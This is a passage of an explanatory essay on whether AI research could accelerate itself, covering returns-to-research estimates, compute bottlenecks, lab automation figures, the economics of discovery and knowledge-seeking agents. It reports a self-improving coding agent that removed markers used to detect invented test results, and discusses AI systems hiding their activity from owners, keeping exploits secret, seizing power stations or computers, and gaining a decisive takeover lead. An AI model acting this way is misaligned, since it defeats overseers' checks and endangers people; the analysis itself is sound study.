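To double efficiency, the AI systems have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the earlier doubling also lets them work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore:

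2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, because each doubling needs 41 percent more work than the last but the workforce grows by more than that. The model predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must stop being accurate before then. With r = 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and with r = 1 they take 12 months every time.

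Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in just under a year.

The formula also assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten. In practice, the ten may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce raised its output by only 41 percent, the doublings with r = 2 would take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, so progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

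### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the work of human programmers, before AI systems take over. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for whole economies:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is the current research effort, and θ is a constant. β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ describes how much a larger workforce adds to output. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is also the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months while research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 2.

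Eth and Davidson report central estimates for five fields from this kind of analysis. The last column applies the formula above to a first doubling of 12 months:

| Field | r | First three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 12, 11.3, 10.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 12, 9.8, 8.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 12, 9.3, 7.1 |
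| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 12, 7.3, 4.5 |

Image recognition is probably the closest of these to current AI, but its estimate is very uncertain, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and at 2.4, each takes a third less time.

The figures also don't quite measure the quantities used in the model. The image-recognition estimate concerns the computing needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run one. The reinforcement-learning estimate concerns data. To measure research effort in image recognition, the analysts counted people who had published papers on it, which treats every author as equally productive. For chess, Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count only people working on the best programs, or everyone in the world working on game-playing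 programs. In a new field, the narrow count grows much faster, which gives a lower r.

A more serious problem, which Erdil and colleagues report, is that often no measure of research effort explained the data significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Research presumably does have an effect, but the data are too noisy to show how large it is.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They raise it because the efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, such as better tools. They think each might double r, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing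 else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

But r can't stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 already used close to 10^26. If a brain can learn so much with about a hundredth of the computation, AI training can probably become much more efficient.

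### Experiments, training runs and people

All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added chips. If so, a large AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than r implies.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers and few chips can compensate by choosing and designing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the number of chips caps research output, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if discoveries made further discoveries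 so much easier that even a fixed team of people would keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing by the amount of calculation, σ was 2.58. When they measured it by how many experiments close to the size of its largest models a company could run, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the largest models grew so quickly that a near-full-size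 experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even as each calculation became cheaper.

Both estimates rest on the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the data. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Because the method relies on changes, a wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it had changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

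The disagreement is mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten near-full-size experiments a year. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train a more powerful model on the same chips, but a near-full-size experiment grows by the same proportion, so the company can still run only ten. If small experiments are enough, it can run twice as many as before. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which is evidence that small experiments are enough. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new design works at that scale.

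Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues put a large run at three months or more. With r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fifth doubling would take only three months, so from then on the AI researchers would need improvements that didn't require training a new model from scratch. They could keep improving an existing model or make training itself faster, but it's unclear how much either would help.

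Tasks that only people can do may also slow the loop. By Amdahl's law, if such tasks take up 5 percent of the work and don't get any faster, research can become at most 20 times as fast. Eth and Davidson reply that the people whose other work AI has taken over could all move to the remaining 5 percent. Better AI would also reduce that share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology both lets AI do more research with the same computing power and leaves fewer tasks to people. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu address.

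### Programs that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program called the Gödel machine in 2003. It starts with a utility function and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code and what is known about its environment. While one part of the program works on its ordinary task, another searches for a proof that switching to new code now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search with the old code. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof. It can also rewrite the part that searches for proofs, so one improvement can help it find the next.

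The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The machine therefore has to skip any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. In practice, this would rule out almost everything AI researchers do. Nobody can prove that a new prompt will make a language model better at fixing bugs, but it's easy to try the prompt on a hundred bugs and count how many the model fixes.

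The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proof with tests of this kind. It starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. The agent examines a record of its failures and changes its own code.
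3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps weaker agents too, because a later improvement may build on one of them. After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to compare several solutions before choosing one. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the results were worse. This suggests that some of the gains compounded, because better agents were also better at improving agents.

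People still chose the language model, the tests and the rule for picking agents, and the agents couldn't change any of these. The model's weights stayed the same, so the system could improve only how the model was used. Tests are also easier to cheat than proofs. In one experiment, an agent raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented test results.

ASI-Evolve (2026) applies a similar cycle to AI research. It proposes network designs, learning algorithms and ways of selecting training data, then tests them and uses the results in later proposals. Some of its designs beat standard human ones on benchmarks. It starts from a collection of human research, and people choose the problem and the scoring method. A better network design doesn't improve ASI-Evolve itself until someone trains a large model with that design and puts the model into the system.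 AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which helped build later versions of the models it runs on, but 1 percent is a very small gain to feed back into research.

### What the laboratories report

The companies that build the largest models have better evidence about the loop than anyone else, but they choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic rates its research on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

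Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

A 26 percent share also doesn't show how much faster the research has become. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of the staff's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be about 35 percent faster. Supervision takes some time, so the gain from these tasks would be smaller, although Claude also speeds up other work. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

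Measures of code suggest a larger effect. Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, and each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review then became the constraint. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Both productivity estimates are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of research.

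OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI expects this work to be valuable, but it doesn't measure how much research the work produced. OpenAI's tests of research skills have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic, note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues find a similar pattern in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published results, where the models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program but solve few complex debugging problems.

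### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures in one rough calculation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model it would if:

returns to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × rise in capability from better software > 1

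They take the returns to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

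The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers are now four times as productive, their productivity has grown by about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 percent, but research effort would have to double to keep the next doubling from taking longer. To reach that threshold, engineers would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers do only part of the research work.

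The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold would also fall to about 8 percent if the returns to research were 1.9, the highest estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. On the other hand, OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for AI coders suggests that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes. Unless software is also improving faster than before, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher. It seems more likely than not that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but the figures are too rough to show how close it is to doing so.

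Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might be brief. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. If AI can speed up only some parts of training, the remaining parts limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes. AI systems may also improve more at tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than at work that is harder to judge.

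*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without such feedback, so outsiders might not notice when the loop becomes self-sustaining. In its model, companies that share their improvements can also sustain a loop together when none could do so alone. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues leaves out another source of feedback, the money that better systems earn, which a company can spend on more chips.

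## How discoveries become money, computing power and other resources

A discovery earns nothing until somebody pays for it or puts it to use. Even then, the discoverer may receive very little of its value. Economists worked out most of the reasons between the 1960s and the 1990s, and nearly all of them apply to AI systems.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

A technique is a non-rival good, which one party can use without leaving less for others. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it can make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. A competitor that obtained the design could use it too, and the first firm would still have it.

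Whether the firm can stop the competitor from using the design is a separate question, which Romer calls excludability. It depends on the law and on technology such as encryption. The firm recovers the cost of the design by selling each drive for more than it costs to make, which it can do only while others can't freely copy the design.

Romer contrasts designs with skills such as the ability to add. A person who can add can't work in two places at once, and training a second person takes as much effort as training the first. This contrast largely disappears for AI because a developer or a thief can copy a trained model's skills as a file, although every running copy needs chips.

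Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, also argues that information is hard to sell because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Unless the law lets the seller control how others use the information, buyers have to guess its value, perhaps from what similar information was worth in the past. The first buyer can also resell copies for almost nothing. Keeping the knowledge in-house only partly solves these problems, because using it tends to reveal it and employees take it with them to other firms.

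A mathematical proof partly avoids the buyer's problem. The buyer can read the theorem first, and a third party can run the proof through a checker such as Lean without showing it to the buyer. But this may give away most of the value. The paint controller who was 99 percent sure of an unproved formula needs to know only that the formula is correct, so it has no reason to buy the proof once a trusted checker has confirmed it. A system with a better scheduling method is in a stronger position because it can sell finished schedules and keep the method secret.

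Arrow expects basic research to earn the least, because its results are mostly useful for further research. Suppose one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, which prompts another to test chemically related metals. The second inventor owes something to the first, but Arrow thinks a patent law that could work out such debts would be impossibly complex.

### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations and that nearly all of it went to customers. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price and keep the saving, unless competition forces it to lower the price. If innovators had kept much of the gain, profits would have risen with productivity. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity growth with changes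 in prices and profits, using national figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

The 2.2 percent combines two estimates. Innovators keep about 7 percent of the gain at first, and their share then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others catch up. Suppose an invention saves the public $100 a year forever. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, $4.48 in the third and so on, for a total of $35. At a discount rate of 9 percent, which I chose for illustration, these payments are worth about 2.2 percent of the whole saving.

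The 2.2 percent figure is an average inferred from a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to any one discovery. Productivity also grows because of public research and better management, which perhaps nobody could have charged for. A firm with a strong drug patent can keep a far larger share, and even a small share of a very valuable discovery can be a large sum.

### Knowing early and finding out

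*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes discovery from foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's weather. Foreknowledge can pay its holder much more than it is worth to society.

In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims in advance. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. One trader secretly learns that the year will be good. She sells the rights to her 80 units of bad-year corn, which she knows will never exist, for 40 units of today's corn. She uses those to buy claims to 133 more units of good-year corn, and ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The harvest is no larger, so her extra 133 units come from the people she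 traded with. Society gains nothing, and whatever she spent on getting the news early was wasted.

If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have changed immediately and nobody would have gained. But public news has social value when people can still change what they produce. Hirshleifer extends the example by letting each person direct a small investment toward either a good year or a bad one. Public news of a good year then gives each person 2.5 more units, while a trader who alone has the news and keeps it private gains 137.5.

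Useful discoveries often have the opposite problem, in that they can be worth much more to everyone together than to the discoverer. Suppose a better drying process would save each of a hundred paint factories $50,000 a year for ten years, and costs $2 million to find. Without discounting, the process is worth $50 million, but the factory that finds it saves only $500,000. If the others copy the process at once, the discoverer loses $1.5 million. It would break even if it could collect about 3 percent of the other factories' savings. If it kept only 2.2 percent of the total, it would receive $1.1 million and would do better not to start the research.

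A discoverer may also profit from knowing a discovery's effects before others do. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, mostly without success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was also the first to know that cotton was about to become much easier to process, and could have speculated on cotton prices, farmland or shipping. Someone who has placed such bets has a reason to publish the discovery, because they profit when the news moves prices. But Whitney could bet only as much money as he could raise, and many other things affect the price of cotton. Hirshleifer concludes that speculative profits might reward an inventor too much or too little, since they don't necessarily depend on how useful the invention is.

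### When to wait for someone else

Each factory in the example would prefer that another do the research. An AI system has the same reason to wait, and it may benefit from waiting even more than a firm does, because it can read a long technical paper in minutes.

How much an AI system should spend on finding a method itself depends on how soon others will publish it. Suppose a method would save the system $50,000 a year for as long as the system runs, and each year there is a 50 percent chance that someone else will publish the method. Finding the method now gives the system an average head start of about two years, worth about $100,000. If the annual chance is only 5 percent, the average head start is 20 years, worth $1 million, provided that the system expects to run that long and values later savings as much as earlier ones.

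An AI system has most reason to do research itself when others are unlikely to do it. For example, a paint factory's controller may be the only one that needs to know why its mixer jams. The system also has a strong reason when the knowledge is worth more because nobody else has it. A system that trades on financial markets can't wait for others to publish their predictions, because prices will already have changed.

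Capturing the gains from a discovery matters less to a system that doesn't need to own them. If a system's final goal is for patients with some disease to recover, it loses nothing when other laboratories copy its drug, and it has a reason to publish the formula. A system that wants money to buy chips loses income with every copy. By Nordhaus's estimate, innovators capture only 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. That gives the second system less reason to pursue discoveries, but the first can also count the 97.8 percent that goes to others.

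### What an AI system can own

An AI system can't own a patent, a bank account or a company share, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It can't be an inventor under American law either. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system as the sole inventor, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the federal appeals court for patent cases held that only a natural person can be an inventor. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, reports that patent laws in the EU and India impose the same requirement. Companies can't be inventors either, but they can own patents.

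The court left open what happens when a person invents something with AI's help, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's guide *Using AI To Innovate* (2026). The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on this in February 2024 and replaced it in November 2025. The new version, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas. Examiners ask whether a person "conceived" the invention, meaning they had a settled idea of the complete solution and not just a goal or a research plan. Both versions rest on the same court decisions, so the patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see the revision as a change of emphasis in favour of granting patents. The position had not changed by late November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S.* (2026).

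The conception rule could leave some discoveries without an owner. If an engineer asks an AI system for a better battery and accepts whatever it designs, it is unclear whether any human conceived the battery. Crowell & Moring advise companies not to assume that operating the tool is enough to count as conception. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that anyone pricing an AI-assisted invention should allow for doubt about who invented it. As the system does more of the work alone, the company's claim to a patent may weaken, giving the company more reason to keep the invention secret.

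An AI system may still influence resources that it doesn't own. A developer that profits from a system's discoveries has reason to run more copies of it on more chips. The system might also have permission to spend from a company account, or might persuade someone to buy things for it. These arrangements could serve the system's final goal, but the legal owner can cancel them. A system that relied on them would need to remain useful to the owner or conceal what it was doing.

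### A theorem, a drug and a broken signature scheme

OpenAI's bound of 9/4 on the matrix multiplication exponent would be almost impossible to sell. The algorithms behind it are far too slow to use, and Dickinson Wright notes that US law excludes abstract ideas from patents. OpenAI published the bound, and Anthropic also published a result in which its model Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. Publishing such results gives the companies a reputation for building capable systems, which can attract customers and investors.

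A drug can earn much more, but it takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a molecule, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, average lung capacity rose among patients on the highest dose and fell slightly among those on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish how well the drug works. Even a successful drug needs larger trials, a regulator's approval and a factory before its sales bring in much money. A company can then charge for each dose, because a pill, unlike its formula, can be used only once. An industrial enzyme could reach the market sooner because it doesn't need clinical trials, but a factory would still have to produce it in quantity.

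Some discoveries don't require a factory, such as the weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. These schemes let a computer confirm that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a US government process to choose schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took about 60 hours to find it, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It worked mostly on its own, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in this type of cryptography.

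Nobody could have used this result to steal anything, because HAWK wasn't in use and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the finding the following month. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme from the process. The public benefited because nobody will now adopt HAWK believing it to be stronger than it is, but Anthropic had no obvious way to charge for that benefit.

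A similar weakness in a scheme that protected bank transfers, however, would be valuable to a thief while the banks didn't know about it, and nearly worthless once they had replaced the scheme. Disclosure would be worth far more to the public, and perhaps much less to the discoverer. A system that wanted money and had no restraints would therefore have a reason to keep such a discovery secret. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need to decide how to respond if a model finds a weakness that immediately affects real systems, and calls for advice from academics, governments and industry.

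The same work illustrates Arrow's point about buyers. Mythos Preview also took about a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the improvement was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. A system that wants to trade its discoveries would benefit from looking for results that buyers can test quickly.

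### Whether a lead could become decisive

The most valuable thing a discovery could bring is power over everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He argues that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain one if its AI went quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Competitors in past technological races were often months or a few years apart; the Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. An AI project that made the transition in a few weeks could therefore finish before the next project began it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

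A head start matters more when capability grows faster. If two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead, the leader is 2^(6/D) times as capable as its rival, where D is the number of months capability takes to double. That is about 1.4 times if capability doubles every year and 64 times if it doubles every month. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on whether gains from AI research compound and keep compounding for long enough.

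It also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret. Less than a month after OpenAI's preprint on the 9/4 bound, Pass had published an explicit algorithm. A secret result would have spread more slowly, but competitors can learn a lot from a product's behaviour, and even knowing that something is possible helps them decide what to look for. Arrow also gives a reason for leaders to slow down. A monopolist that earns $10 million a year and would earn $15 million with a new method gains only $5 million from inventing it. An outsider who could license the same method to a competitive industry might gain the full $15 million.

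An AI project might keep secrets better than an ordinary company, since copies of a model don't leave for a competitor as employees sometimes do. But a competitor that stole the model's weights would get the model's skills as well as its discoveries.

A leader also needs factories, materials, energy and people. In Romer's account, a better design raises what each factory can produce, but it doesn't supply the factory. Suppose the leader has two factories and a method that triples their output, while its rivals have ten ordinary factories. The leader produces as much as six ordinary factories, which is still less than its rivals produce. The leader could use its profits to build more factories, but that takes time and is hard to hide, and the rivals may learn the method before it has finished.

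Bostrom would reply that a superintelligence could find ways around this, perhaps by persuading people to work for it or by inventing much faster ways to manufacture things. Romer's argument doesn't rule that out. But each of these methods would have to work in practice before the leader gained any factories from it, and a new manufacturing process would probably need experiments that take time.

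Discoveries in medicine, materials and most weapons need factories to take effect, which is a good reason to doubt that they would give an AI system a sudden lead. This objection is weaker for discoveries that can take effect through existing computers. A system that secretly knew how to break widely used encryption could act on other people's machines within hours, before anyone had time to copy the discovery. It would still depend on people to run the power stations and repair the chips, unless it could already replace them.

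## Systems whose final goal is discovery

A system that values discovery for its own sake values chips, energy and money only as means to discovery. It might run a paint factory, for example, but only to pay for its research.

### Minsky's machine

The best-known example is a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis. In the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky suggested that such a program might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, the machine takes over the whole solar system and, without malice, uses the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

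The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals zero, lie on one line. A machine could search for such a zero off the line, which would disprove the hypothesis, or for a proof. David Platt and Tim Trudgian checked more than 12 trillion zeros for *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²* (2021) and found all of them on the line. But checking zeros one by one can never prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many. If the hypothesis were one of Gödel's unprovable truths, the machine would search forever, and another computer would always be useful to it.

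The story assumes that the machine's goal has no natural end, even though a proof would seem to settle the hypothesis. Bostrom argues that the machine, like his agent with 32 paperclips, can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. A proof might contain a mistake, and so might the program that checked it. Suppose the machine gives its finished proof a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and each independent check cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check raises its probability of success by 0.9 millionths, the second by 0.09 millionths, and each later check by a smaller amount that is never zero.

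The tiny gains from repeated checks matter only if the machine gives no weight to anything else. If each check carried a penalty of a billionth of the value of success, the machine would stop after three. But a penalty that small wouldn't protect anyone while the machine was still looking for a proof. If seizing a country's power stations would raise its chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, only a penalty worth more than a tenth of the value of success would deter it. A designer who wanted to rule out such seizures would have to penalize side effects by more than the largest gain the machine might expect from a seizure.

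A system whose final goal is discovery also has reason to seek more computing power only if that power would help and if it matters when the answer arrives. If each extra line of a proof makes the search ten times as long, a computer a thousand times as powerful can search only three lines further in the same time, and a new idea might achieve far more. If the timing doesn't matter and the system predicts that nobody will switch it off, it can run a small computer for a very long time.

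Finally, the machine has to be able to act in the world. A program that can only print proofs for mathematicians to read can't build a power station unless it first persuades somebody to help or breaks into other computers. Minsky's story is therefore a good reason not to give a powerful agent an open-ended question and unlimited means, but it doesn't show that every theorem-proving program is dangerous.

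### Agents that seek information

Settling one hypothesis is a narrow kind of discovery. Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, defined an agent whose final goal is to learn about its environment in general. The agent considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives each program a starting weight, with more weight for simpler ones, and combines their predictions into a weighted average called ξ (xi). In the form that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives, the agent maximises the expected value of:

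−log ξ(h)

Here h is the history of what the agent has done and observed. A history that ξ considered improbable scores highly.

This makes sense as a measure of learning when the environment involves no chance. Each program then predicts exactly one observation after each action, and a wrong prediction rules it out. If the programs that remain after an observation hold a quarter of the total weight, the agent scores 2 bits. The true program is never ruled out, which limits the total score. If that program started with a weight of one in a thousand, the agent can never score more than about 10 bits. A knowledge-seeking agent might therefore run out of things to learn, although it would seldom be certain that it had.

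Knowledge-seeking agents don't have to divide their time between exploring and using what they have found. A reward-seeking agent, by contrast, may settle for a fairly good option and never try a better one. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), Orseau's agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, meaning that the value of its behaviour, measured in information, approaches the best that any agent could achieve there. This guarantee applies to an idealized agent, since no real computer can consult every possible program, and it doesn't limit how long the agent may take to get close.

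This first design fails when the agent can observe random noise. Suppose an agent has two buttons and can make ten presses in total. One button opens a door to reveal a light that is either always red or always blue, and the agent is 90 percent sure that it's red. The other button flips a fair coin. Opening the door for the first time scores 0.47 bits on average, but each coin flip scores 1 bit, so the agent flips the coin ten times and never opens the door. *On the Computability* describes another failure. If the agent's model allows for programs that stop producing observations, its probabilities may not add up to 1, and it may then fail to choose the one action that would tell two possible worlds apart.

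Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter dealt with noise in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their agent maximises the expected change in its own beliefs:

information gain = Σ w(ν | h) × log [w(ν | h) / w(ν)]

w(ν) is the weight the agent first gave to a possible environment ν, w(ν | h) is the weight after the history h, and the sum covers all the environments. A coin flip changes none of the weights if the agent already knows the coin is fair, so it scores zero. The agent opens the door. Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent even learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that it expects to leave it in an inescapable trap, where there would be little left to learn.

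A knowledge-seeking agent also gains nothing by deceiving itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau imagined giving four kinds of agent a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the highest possible reward. An agent with a goal defined by its observations, such as seeing the words "hypothesis proved", sets the box to show those words. An agent that wants to predict correctly can make the box show the same picture forever. But a knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from the box, because it would already know what it had chosen to see.

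Minsky's machine might therefore never look for a proof if its designers had rewarded it for a signal that it could fake. It could still be harmful. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like one whose only task is to survive, since it can collect its false rewards only while its code remains intact. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps investigating the real world, which is useful in a scientist, but its formula includes no penalty for breaking things to learn how they break.

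### Whether curiosity would protect people

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safeguard. In an April 2023 interview with Fox News, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". Introducing his company xAI that July, he said that "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity".

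A curious system would have some reason to preserve what is on Earth. If it destroyed a species or a language before studying it, it could lose information that it had no way to recover, and it wouldn't know which questions it might want to ask later. The Earth also has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass, so a system that could reach the rest would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone.

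But Musk compares keeping humanity with having nothing in its place, while the system would compare it with the best other use of the same matter and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that people aren't the most efficient way to produce understanding. Suppose a city yields 100 units of new information this year and half as much each year after that, while a particle detector on the same site would yield 20 units every year. By the fourth year the city yields 12.5 units, and a system that wanted only information would replace it with the detector, though it could keep the city's records.

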